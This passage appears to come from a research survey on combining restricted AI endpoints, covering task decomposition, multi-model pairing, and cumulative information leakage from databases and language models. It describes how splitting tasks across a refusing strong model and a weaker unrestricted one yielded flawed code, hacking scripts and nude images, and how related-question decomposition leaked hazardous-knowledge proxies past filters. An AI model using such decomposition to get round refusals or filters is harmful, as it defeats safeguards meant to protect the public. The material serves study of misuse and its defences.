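Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that the method breaks down on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. Solving it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They again supplied the strategy, asked for one move per call and required the chosen move to lead by three votes. With 11 pieces on each side, or 143 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14% of runs without voting and 76% with it. With 12 pieces on each side, or 168 moves, it solved 0% without voting and 16% with it.

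A method that had worked for a million moves in one puzzle mostly failed within 168 moves in another. Pushkin and Abbé traced the failures to a few hard steps. o4-mini rarely made mistakes on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on these, so the votes converged on the wrong move. Because each call sees only the current position, no later call could detect the mistake and go back. The reliability of the worst step therefore matters more than the average reliability, and a tester who samples steps at random can easily miss the worst step.

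They recovered part of the loss by splitting the task into larger parts. When the replies for a move disagreed, their program asked the model for eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before, then took a vote among the longer answers. Success rose to 100% with 11 pieces and 56% with 12. An endpoint that returned only one move per call would have prevented this, so a tight limit on output can do the most damage at the steps where voting on single moves no longer works.

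The hard steps also differed between models. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining several models might therefore help, and a caller with accounts at more than one provider could try this.

### Who writes the plan, and who does the work

In both puzzles, people supplied the strategy. In *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a model plans the work instead. This "decomposer", guided by a few handwritten examples, reads a question, writes the first sub-question and names the component that should answer it. An ordinary program sends the sub-question to that component, records the answer and requests the next sub-question from the decomposer, until the decomposer signals that it has finished. The component may be the same model with different examples, another decomposer or a search engine. The program handles storing and forwarding as the beaver script did, but a model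 now splits the task and chooses where each part goes.

One of Khot and colleagues' tasks was to take the letters at a given position in several words and join them. For the first letters of "Jack Ryan", the system splits the text into words, finds the first letter of each and merges the results into "J R". GPT-3, the OpenAI model they used, had trouble picking out a letter by its position, so they split that step into listing the letters with their positions and then selecting one. The system's accuracy stayed close to 100% on inputs longer than its examples. A single prompt that spelled out the same steps in full did worse, so the separate calls contributed something beyond the instructions.

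The largest headline gains came from fixing a formatting problem, so they provide little evidence about reasoning. On two sets of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 95% and from 36% to 50.6%, but the extra call only extracted the final number from working that the model had already written.

For questions that required a search, they also tried much smaller models, with 0.7 to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to answer the sub-questions. They still used GPT-3-sized models to break down the questions, because only those could reliably do so in the required form. The models are now long out of date, but the experiment shows that small models could take over the answering before they could take over the planning.

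Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, instead moved as much work as possible out of the model and into a conventional program, the "host". The setting is a 3D scene editor in which users type requests in ordinary language. Gowda tested nine models on 88 cases, first with each model composing the whole edit and then with the host working out whatever it could from the text of the request. The table gives the results for the smallest model, a 494-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

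| Subtask | Smallest model, before | Smallest model, after | Fable 5.1, before | Fable 5.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Finding the objects meant | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Extracting values | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Requests with several operations | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Naming an unlabelled object | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

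The smallest model nearly catches up with one of the strongest. It also became much cheaper to run, because its average reply shrank from 1,385 tokens to 26. But the scores for choosing operations and finding objects match because the host works out nearly all of those answers without consulting any model. A fair test of recombination would therefore credit that capability to the calling program. Gowda's design raises weak models to the level of the host's rules, but it can also lower strong ones to that level. The host was worse than the best models at choosing the operation, so Fable 5.1's score on that task fell from 100% to 86%.

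Naming an unlabelled object was the one task Gowda could not split. Gowda found no rule that could do it, so the models still had to, and the larger ones mostly did better. The test had only nine such cases, so the gap between 67% and 100% is three objects. The host can find "the objects meant" only because a person has already named them, so the other subtasks depend on the one that could not be split. Gowda measured a single application and acknowledges that the approach does not obviously extend to areas without discrete, nameable objects, such as prose style.

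### One call or many

If an endpoint accepts long requests, a caller could save effort by packing many subtasks into one request. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reduces accuracy. For each model, they chose unrelated questions that it had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them into one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when a prompt contained ten graduate-level science questions.

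Li and colleagues found that models write less working for each question as the number of questions grows. The working per question typically shrinks in proportion to k⁻⁰·⁵⁴, where k is the number of questions, so each of ten questions gets about 29% of the working it would get alone. Models still answer easy questions correctly, but first go wrong on those that need long working. Nearly all replies stayed well within the models' length limits, so lack of space did not cause the failures.

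The loss varies widely. On the full set of science questions, including those a model did not reliably solve, batches of six lowered Opus 5's score by only 0.9 points, but lowered the score of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 by 25.5. Moderate packing therefore has little effect on a strong model's accuracy. With weaker models, or questions that need long working, a provider that allows only one question per call may be improving the answers the caller gets. These questions were independent, so separating them lost nothing. The result does not show that splitting helps when the parts of a task depend on each other.

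### What makes a residue large

Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important tasks that nobody can feasibly break into small enough steps, but the experiments suggest where to look for them.

A chain of dependent subtasks can be fully split into separate calls if the caller can write down each intermediate result and pass it on. Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, showed models examples of two simple operations and then asked for both at once. When the operations applied to different parts of the input, as in turning "684 cat" into "685 CAT", the largest Llama 2 model was right 97% of the time. When both applied to the same words, as in turning "bell ford" into "FORD BELL", it was right 37% of the time, although it scored 100% on each operation separately. A script would avoid this problem by sending the words to one call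 for swapping and passing the result to another for capitals.

Tasks whose parts depend on each other are harder to split. How much each of the 24 beaver studies should count depends on what the others measured, so the script can't settle them one at a time in any order. It can compare them two at a time, which takes 276 calls, or three at a time, which takes 2,024, but a pattern that appears only across the whole set may not show up in any pair or triple. The 24 summaries total 1,920 words, and the summary endpoint accepts 1,000. If the provider doubled that limit, the endpoint could at least process all the summaries together, so how much of the task the script can't reproduce depends on the restriction as well as the task.

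Splitting a task can also lose tacit context, because each call receives only what the script sends. A summary made without the information that flood size matters may leave it out, and every later step that relies on the summary then lacks it too. The script has kept the original extracts, but it could recover the missing detail only if it had instructions specifying what to look for. In Gowda's editor, somebody had written down this kind of context in advance as object names, and Gowda counts writing and maintaining them as part of the work the approach requires.

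The plan may be the largest part of the work. Where small models did well, someone or something more capable had usually done the planning: people in the two puzzles, the programmer who wrote the host program in Gowda's editor, and a larger model in the searches by Khot and colleagues. The beaver script could use four answers from the yes/no endpoint to choose among 16 plans, but its programmer would have had to write all 16. The script could also use the endpoint to assemble a new plan word by word. A 50-word plan carries about 780 bits, so the capacity limit would allow this in as few as 780 yes/no calls.

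Those answers would be useful only if the model behind the endpoint could distinguish good plans from bad ones. In that case, the script recovers a planning ability that the endpoint's restrictions blocked. If the models behind all three endpoints are too small to do this, the user has to get the plan from another source.

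## Combining models that have different limits

A different model could supply the missing plan, or any other part of a task that the first model can't or won't do. Two models are complementary for a task if each supplies something the other lacks. The best-studied case pairs a strong, restricted model with a weak, unrestricted one. In the closure calculation, skill and willingness are the two inputs of one rule, and the strong model supplies only the skill while the weak model supplies only the willingness.

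Jones and colleagues designed a formal model for cases where AI models have different limits, released in 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. In it, a bounded caller chooses from a set of models M at each turn. If M holds one model, or several copies of one, this reduces to ordinary misuse of a single model. A caller therefore gains from having several models only where their strengths differ.

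In the ICML version, Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a task if it fails to do the task by itself, because this is what developers usually test. They also considered defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce malicious output, but found this both too strict and too lax. It would make a spell-checker unsafe, since a spell-checker will correct a threatening letter. It would also classify a powerful model as safe if it refused every malicious request, even if its harmless answers let a weaker model finish a dangerous task. They propose treating safety as a property of all the models in circulation together, so a new release can make older models more dangerous.

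Glukhov and colleagues had already argued that one censored model can be enough to complete a task if every part of the task is harmless. Adding a less restricted model extends the argument to tasks that have an objectionable part however the caller splits them.

### The code experiment

Jones and colleagues' main experiment was on code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming questions and three possible flaws for each, giving 300 cases. The researchers paired three restricted models (Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from least to most capable) with five freely downloadable ones. GPT-4 graded the results, counting a success only if the code worked and contained the intended flaw.

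Each model also worked alone in two baselines. In the first, it received the whole task in one prompt. In the second, it did every part of the split task itself, which shows whether a gain comes from adding another model or from splitting the task. The table gives success rates for the downloadable models.

| Downloadable model | Alone, single prompt | Alone, split task | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
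|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% |

The Claude models nearly always refused when used alone, so Opus and Sonnet scored 0% under both baselines and Haiku scored at most 3.0%. Most of the downloadable models nearly always answered, but often could not write working code. Llama 2 70B gained the most from pairing, rising from at most 3.3% alone to 42.7% with Opus.

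Other pairs gained much less. Mixtral rose from 25.3% to 31.3% with Opus, but the standard errors are 2.5 and 2.7 points. Assuming the two rates are independent, the six-point difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, too small to rule out chance.

Jones and colleagues conclude that success rises as either model improves, but their evidence is uneven. Llama 2 70B did almost as well with Haiku as with the more capable Opus. Llama 2 70B was much more successful than Llama 2 13B, but Mixtral did worse than the smaller Mistral 7B with every partner.

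Using GPT-4 as the grader avoided paying security experts to label 12,000 outputs, but it is a weakness because GPT-4 can make mistakes, and some of the authors found it hard to judge the code without a language model's help. The authors argue that the largest jumps are big enough to hold up despite grading errors. Their image experiment avoids this weakness because people labelled the results, without knowing which system had made each image. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refuses to make nude images, but combining it with the downloadable Stable Diffusion v1.5 produced acceptable ones in 14%, 30% and 54% of cases on three sets of prompts, compared with 4%, 2% and 12% for the best single model on each set.

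The code experiment had no version of Opus without refusals, so it cannot show whether the pairs recovered an ability that Opus's refusals had blocked or created a new one. Recovery seems more likely, since Opus wrote both the questions and the flaws.

### When the weaker model divides the work

In the second half of the paper, the weaker model takes over the planning. It generates harmless tasks related to the original one, the restricted model solves them, and the weaker model then attempts the original task using those solutions as examples.

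On 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Opus. Mistral 7B's rate rose from 2.3% to between 3.8% and 6.2%, depending on its partner, a gain close to the margin of error. These gains are smaller than the best ones in the first experiment, but the tasks also differed, so the change of planner may not be the reason.

In another test, Mistral 7B and Opus had to write tweets that would lower a user's opinion of a politician. Combining the models improved results by 5% when the tweets had one target and by 33% when the same tweets had to work on two. Jones and colleagues infer that combining models matters more for harder tasks. But GPT-4 simulated the targets, using the histories of accounts from a Russian disinformation operation, so the result is weak evidence about real people.

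None of these experiments tests several tightly restricted endpoints. The downloadable models had few restrictions and could attempt the whole task. The Claude models refused certain subjects but would otherwise write a complete program in one call. The beaver script has no endpoint as permissive as either type of model. Jones and colleagues suggest that models with different tools, information or specialisations could also complement one another, but they did not test this.

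### Whether the effect holds for newer models

The language models in those experiments date from 2023 and 2024. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) paired newer restricted models with a small downloadable one on 50 multiple-choice biosecurity questions. Where the restricted model refused most questions, pairing raised the success rate greatly, from 1.3% to 45.3% with GPT-5 and from 3.0% to 41.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o3-mini already answered most of the questions, and its rate rose only from 77.7% to 82.0%.

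The low starting rates exaggerate the gain, because refusals count as wrong answers and random guessing would beat 1.3%. The small model alone is the fairer baseline, because it scored close to chance. With four options per question, for example, chance is 25%, so the gain with GPT-5 would be about 20 percentage points instead of 44.

*Magnet* (2026) reports a related test that spread each task over separate sessions with a single model. Splitting the tasks raised success for many models but made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. All these results come from laboratories, and *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) cautions that such experiments do not show how common the practice is. Measuring that would require providers' private logs.

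### Several models against one at equal cost

Researchers can use harmless tasks to measure what combining models adds when none of them refuses. Five models that exchange answers over three rounds make 15 calls, so the fair comparison is with one model that also makes 15 calls, not with a single call.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of multi-agent systems, in which several models, or several copies of one, read each other's output. Compared with repeated sampling or a baseline with the same budget, these systems were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average and did no better in 74% of comparisons. In one study, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, which was better than a single answer (67.0%) but worse than a simple vote over five answers (74.7%). Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the averages apply to this collection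 and not to the whole field.

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for a team with separate roles. The team used two to three times as much computation as the single agent, but both scored 73.9%.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) finds that mixture-of-agents, in which models build on the answers of an earlier layer of models, gives more accuracy for its computation than voting on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran mixture-of-agents on the same benchmark with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 7.2 points lower than voting with the same amount of computation. The advantage evidently depends on the models and the set-up.

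Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect one model to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single model could read, and M = g(C) the messages that several models pass between them. Because M is computed from C, it cannot carry more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A single model that makes perfect use of C should therefore do at least as well as a team working from M. Tran and Kiela tested three families of models on questions that require linking several facts, giving single models and teams equal budgets of reasoning tokens. The single model matched or beat the teams at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

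Real models use long or noisy inputs imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single model starts losing information. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a proof that the relative advantage of teams grows without limit as tasks require more successive steps. The million-move solution to Towers of Hanoi is an extreme example.

For recombination, the more important assumption is that one model can read all of C and will answer. A customer with unrestricted access to such a model should normally just use it. A customer with only restricted endpoints may have no such model, and then the inequality doesn't usefully limit what a combination could add. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that multi-agent systems are easiest to justify when their parts differ substantively, for instance in permissions, underlying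 models or owners.

### When each model holds part of the information

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three conditions under which communication between models can raise accuracy: the models have different information, an outside check can reject wrong answers, or the models make different mistakes. Restricted endpoints can meet any of these conditions, but meeting one does not guarantee higher accuracy.

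The most natural case is models with different information, since one endpoint may search a database that another cannot. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this case with 65 decisions and 15 models. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. The facts that all four know count against the correct choice, a hill. One agent also knows that the river level is just below the bridge to one of the alternatives, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined, so the task contains a conjunctive dependency.

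Across all tasks, groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7%. The agents could use information once one of them had mentioned it, but they mostly failed to mention it or ask for it, and settled early on the answer that the shared facts favoured. In a similar test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.2% in debate and 92.5% with all the evidence in one prompt. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%.

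A calling program can avoid much of this problem because the models don't need to talk to each other. The program can collect every fact and put them all in one request, as long as an endpoint accepts that much text. If the text is too long, the program can still control what each call has to report. Li, Naito and Shirado found that a simple structured procedure for sharing information substantially improved the groups' results.

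### When models make different mistakes

Mixing different models helps more reliably than adding copies of one. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) finds that, with the same number of agents, a mixture of models beat the best single model on a formal-logic benchmark. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), four leading models working together matched or beat the strongest of them on three benchmarks.

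Some systems also perform well for their cost. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes a model trained to direct others. On MMLU, an older and easier test of general knowledge, it scored higher than a consensus of five answers from Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, and cost less. According to *ToolOrchestra* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model that directs other models and tools outscored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 at a given budget on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Both results favour combining models, but both relied on a specially trained directing model, and a customer would have to supply that training.

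*Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that chooses among models for each programming job. In the paper's updated results, which use models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the system matches or exceeds the strongest baseline on every measure. A single model already scored 97% or more on some correctness tests, so there was little left to gain. The gains were larger in how fast the finished code ran.

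Poorly chosen combinations can do worse than a single model. In *You're Hired* (2026), the best single model solved 65.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A team of the models with the highest individual scores solved 60.2% when its members refined one another's answers, but 73.9% when another method merged their answers. Combining models that make different mistakes can also add little. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, which made their errors less correlated but improved voting accuracy by only 0.3 points.

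### Choosing the right model

A program that calls several models could send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, which is called routing. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routing methods on 21 datasets and 33 models. No model was best at everything, so choosing well among them could improve on using any one alone, but several methods, including the commercial router OpenRouter, failed to beat the best single model.

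*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the benchmark's averages for a pool of 20 small models. The best single model scored 68.0% and the best router 71.9%. Choosing the best model for each question in hindsight would have scored 91.6%.

Part of that last figure is due to luck. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. But routers also miss real differences in ability. On questions that at most three of the models answered correctly, two of the leading routers were right less than a quarter of the time. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) attributes this to routers having to predict from the question alone which model will succeed. More training data and larger routing models raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points.

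If there is an outside check, the caller can apply the success test r(o) in Jones and colleagues' formula after each call and try one model after another until an answer passes. With 20 models this takes at most 20 calls, and the caller gets close to the score of the perfect choice without predicting which model will succeed. This suits programming, where a caller can run the code against tests, but no comparable test exists for whether a report has weighed the evidence on beavers fairly.

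### When one available model can do the whole task

Combining models matters less once a single model that the caller can use is able to do everything. The gain from a combination is

gain = P(combination) − P(best available model alone)

and it shrinks to nothing as the second term approaches 100%. Brown and colleagues' questions illustrate the point. Only about 1% of the candidates were refused by a restricted model, too hard for the small ones and still answerable by a strong model. For every question that remained, several other strong models had agreed on an answer. Someone with access to those models would not have needed a combination. Tran and Kiela also cite earlier work in which the benefits of multi-agent systems shrank, and sometimes reversed, as the underlying models improved.

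The code experiment partly fits this pattern. Compared with its better baseline, Llama 2 70B gained up to 39 points from a partner, while Mistral 7B gained up to 25 and Mixtral up to 6. The two models that scored 0% alone gained at most 11 and 4 points, presumably because they were too weak to finish the task even with help. Llama 2 70B, which gained the most, achieved little alone but could use the help. Five models are too few to establish a rule, and Mixtral gained little even though it scored only 25.3% alone and had plenty of room to improve.

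How far the objection applies depends on which models are available. A customer with only standard access does not benefit from what GPT-6 Astra will do under Daybreak Blue. As long as the most capable models are restricted and the unrestricted ones are weaker, some tasks will be too hard for the unrestricted models but within the ability of the restricted ones. Better downloadable models will remove tasks from this group, and more capable restricted models will add harder ones.

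The objection is also about ability, but some restrictions limit access. A model that could write the whole beaver report on its own would still need the search endpoint if only that endpoint could read the database containing the relevant studies.

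## Learning restricted information from many permitted answers

A database provider usually wants customers to learn some things from the data but not others. Suppose a company's salary database reports totals but refuses any question about fewer than five people. A caller asks what the ten people in one department earn together, and the answer is $600,000. The caller then asks about the same group without the head of department, and the answer is $520,000, so the head earns $80,000. The database would have refused a direct question about the head's salary, but it allowed these two questions because they covered ten people and nine people.

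Deducing the salary is a conjunctive dependency because it requires both totals. Information can also leak gradually, when answers make one conclusion more likely without proving it. Cumulative leakage is the restricted information that someone can infer by combining many permitted answers.

### Why a minimum group size fails

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) analyses databases that hold n records and answer questions only about groups of between k and n − k people. Without the upper limit, a caller could ask about everyone, then about everyone except one person, and subtract. With a minimum of five, the salary database answers questions about the department of ten only if it holds records for at least 15 people.

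The subtraction works for anyone whose description splits into two parts, A and B. If q is the total for a group, then

q(A and B) = q(A) − q(A and not B)

In one of the paper's examples, each query on a database of twelve employees must cover at least two people. Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science, so her salary can't be queried directly. But the five women earn $90,000 in total, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000. Denning and her co-authors call the group of four an individual tracker, which has the form "A and not B" (here, women who are not computer science professors). They credit the method to Schlörer for counts and to Palme for totals.

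They also found a general tracker, which works for every record. It is any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members. For a group C that is too small to ask about directly,

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone)

The men and Dodd earn $119,000 together, the women (including Dodd) earn $90,000, and everyone together earns $194,000. Adding the first two figures counts Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the third shows that she earns $15,000.

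Raising the minimum group size does not help much. In a database of 40 people with a minimum of five, any group of 10 to 30 people is a general tracker. Such trackers can exist until the minimum exceeds a quarter of the database, and a method that uses two overlapping groups works with minimums of up to a third. With a minimum of 14, the database of 40 would answer queries only about groups of 14 to 26 people, and individual trackers would probably still exist. Denning and colleagues conclude that severe limits on group size can ruin a database as a source of statistics without protecting its records.

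Finding a tracker also takes few queries. In a medical database, Schlörer found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to identify 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Someone who knows ten such facts about a patient could find an individual tracker in at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) queries.

A minimum group size fails to protect restricted information because the database checks each question separately. *Secure Databases* (1979) criticizes access controls in general for keeping no history of the information already given out.

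### When separate services hold the pieces

The facts needed for a deduction may also be held by different services. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave each of several AI agents its own table. For example, one table links customer numbers to names, another links customer numbers to purchases, and a third links products to health conditions through insurance claims. Someone who combined them could infer that a named man with no diagnosed heart condition is monitoring himself for one, although no single table contains that information.

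The researchers built 119 scenarios, some leading to private conclusions and others to harmless ones, and used the model Qwen3-32B as the questioner. When the agents also ran on Qwen3-32B and only reasoned before answering, they blocked 31.1% of the sensitive queries. When they also considered what the questioner might be trying to infer, they blocked 88.8%. This caution also hurt honest users, as success on the harmless scenarios was between 53% and 62% across the three models tested as defenders, compared with 65% to 76% under lighter defences.

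The agents struck a better compromise when they shared their records of the conversation and each had a veto. They blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive queries, while 66% to 70% of the harmless tasks succeeded. Agents run by competing companies would have no shared record.

Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan for each scenario, so they describe their leakage figures as an approximate upper bound. A questioner who had to work out which tables to combine would presumably do worse.

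### Measuring what a language model gives away

Subtraction can reveal a salary exactly, but a language model's answers usually only shift what a user believes. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) measure that shift in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They distinguish a user who tries to make a model write something forbidden from an inferring user, who can deduce what they want to know from text the model is allowed to write. A filter that blocks every forbidden text stops only the first kind of user.

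Let q be a restricted question, a* its correct answer, and h the useful material that the user has collected from the model's replies. The user's belief in a* is p(a* | q) before the exchange and p(a* | h, q) after it. The leakage is

p(a* | h, q) × log [p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q)]

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the correct answer now seems to the user. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, so the logarithm alone would treat them the same, although only the first user has learned the answer. The leakage measure therefore multiplies the logarithm by the user's final belief in the correct answer. With base-2 logarithms, the leakage is 2.85 for the first user and 0.03 for the second.

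The leakage depends heavily on what the user already knows. It is 1.66 if the replies raise a user's belief from 25% to 90%, but 0.07 if they raise it from 85% to 90%. A provider therefore cannot determine the leakage from the text of its answers alone.

Glukhov and colleagues ran their experiment on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions designed as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They selected 126 questions on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on computer security that automatic safety filters would block if a user asked them directly. A small model acted as the inferring user. It sent a larger model up to six related questions, in two rounds of three, and then used the replies to answer the original question. Filters checked the exchanges, and the small model received no reply from any they flagged.

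The researchers compared this with PAIR, an automated jailbreaking method they adapted for the same purpose. The 2025 paper presents its main results as charts, which show that the related questions leaked more information than PAIR did. An earlier version, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), covers only biology and chemistry but reports average leakage as numbers.

| Small model | Subject | Related questions | Jailbreak |
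|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance (p = 0.317), but the other three differences are statistically significant. The related questions also triggered fewer filter flags. With Mistral in biology, they averaged 0.34 flags per attempt, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak.

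In the 2025 experiments, the related questions still worked against a version of Llama 3.1 70B that the researchers had trained to forget hazardous material. This training had cut the model's score on the whole WMDP test from 66% to 37.5%. The questions still worked plausibly because the model retained much of the ordinary science behind the answers. However, the researchers lacked the resources to tune the forgetting procedure, and a better version might have resisted the questions.

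The measure subtracts the small model's initial beliefs, which is most of what a fair test of recombination requires. However, it does not separate the larger model's knowledge from the benefit of working through six smaller questions. There is no split-task baseline like the one Jones and colleagues used, so some of the measured leakage may come from the small model making better use of its existing knowledge. The test questions are also only proxies, which experts did not consider explicitly dangerous.

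The method failed when a question had no useful parts. Some restricted questions asked for a single fact, and the small model could do little except restate the question. Many of the computer-security questions depended on a long piece of code that the small model left out of its smaller questions, so the larger model had no code to analyze. Both failures are forms of residue. A filter on the direct question protects such information better than it protects a conclusion that follows from several ordinary facts.

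### What a limit on leakage costs

A provider could try to guarantee that no answer leaks more than a small amount, ε, on average. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple method that returns the real answer with some probability and an empty one otherwise. If the worst answer would leak 1 bit and the limit is 0.1 bits, the provider can return only one real answer in ten. Honest users of the same endpoint then lose 90% of its value.

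A cleverer mechanism might lose less, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for any mechanism. For an honest user who wants information about some question U,

useful information per answer ≤ ε + H(U | R) + L

Here H(U | R) is the uncertainty about U that would remain for someone who knew the restricted answer R, and L is how much the reply reveals about permitted conclusions. The sum H(U | R) + L must be taken at its lowest value across all restricted questions and inferring users that the provider guards against.

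Suppose a pharmacist wants to know which of two medicines is dangerous with a third. The answer is one bit of information. If restricted knowledge about poisons would settle the question, H(U | R) is zero. If the reply also reveals nothing about permitted conclusions, the pharmacist can get at most ε, or 0.1 bits. For a question about beavers and flooding, knowledge of poisons doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so the limit doesn't make the answer less useful. Safety and usefulness therefore conflict mainly where honest and harmful questions have overlapping answers.

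These limits apply to one answer. For k answers, Glukhov and colleagues limit the total information revealed to k × ε plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another once the restricted answer is fixed. In the salary database, each total reveals almost nothing about the head's salary, but once that salary is fixed, either total determines the other. The extra term is therefore large, and a strict limit on each answer does little to limit what the two totals reveal together. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that limiting what each AI agent in a chain reveals does not adequately limit what the whole chain reveals.

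The proof of the rule for k answers also has a gap, because the definition of leakage counts only restricted conclusions. Suppose a restricted conclusion has probability 1/2, two permitted ones have probability 1/4 each, and the model gives two yes/no answers. If the restricted conclusion is true, each answer is an independent coin toss. Under one permitted conclusion both answers are "yes", and under the other both are "no". A single answer leaves the probability of the restricted conclusion at exactly 1/2, so it leaks nothing, and the answers are independent once the conclusion is fixed. The rule therefore allows no total leakage. But a "yes" followed by a "no" can occur only if the restricted conclusion is true, and the average leakage from both answers is about 0.1 bits. The rule holds if the measure also counts permitted conclusions. The limit on usefulness does not depend on the rule.

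### A budget for the whole series

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and others introduced in 2006, offers a limit that does add up. It requires the database to give slightly random answers, so that no single person's record has much effect on them. Take any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible answers. A mechanism M satisfies the definition with parameter ε if

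Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

This ε limits a ratio of probabilities, so it differs from the ε in Glukhov and colleagues' limits. With ε = 0.1, changing one person's salary makes any answer at most 10.5% more likely. If a caller knows everyone else's salary and thinks the head's salary is equally likely to be either of two values, the caller can be at most 52.5% sure of either value after one answer.

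Under the basic composition rule, the ε values of successive answers add up. Twenty answers at 0.1 each give a total of 2, at which point the caller in the example could be up to 88% sure. A provider that sets a limit of 2 has to stop after the twentieth answer. The provider does not need to check whether the questions form a tracker, because the total holds for any twenty questions, including ones chosen after seeing earlier answers.

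This protection makes the answers less accurate. Suppose no salary exceeds $200,000. At ε = 0.1, the standard method adds random noise to each total with a standard deviation of about $2.8 million. That much noise makes a total for ten people useless and prevents anyone from finding the head's salary by subtracting one total from another. For 100,000 employees who together earn $6 billion, the same noise is only about 0.05% of the total. If the provider wanted to answer 200 questions within the same budget, each answer would have to use ε = 0.01, and the noise would be ten times larger.

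According to the US standards agency NIST, large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully. It suits them because they publish statistics about large groups. An endpoint that returned only counts or averages from a large database could use differential privacy in the same way, even if a caller combined that endpoint with others, as long as the others had no separate access to the records.

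### Why free text is harder to budget

Before a provider can count an answer against a budget, it has to specify what it is protecting. In a salary database, that is one person's record. A language model's knowledge has no equivalent unit, because a restricted conclusion may follow from facts in hundreds of textbooks. Glukhov and colleagues could measure leakage because each multiple-choice question came with a marked correct answer. A provider of a general assistant would have to write its own list of harmful conclusions. Answers that helped someone reach a harmful conclusion missing from the list would not count against the budget, while a very broad list would make most useful answers count.

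Even a precisely defined secret can leak through ordinary text. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studies models that have a secret in their context and correctly refuse to reveal it, and finds that their harmless outputs still carry information about it. An adversary trained to recover such secrets extracted full Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A nine-digit number carries only about 30 bits, so even a yes/no endpoint could in principle reveal one in 30 calls. The paper suggests that protecting such secrets may require mathematical guarantees on how the model generates text, in addition to training and filters.

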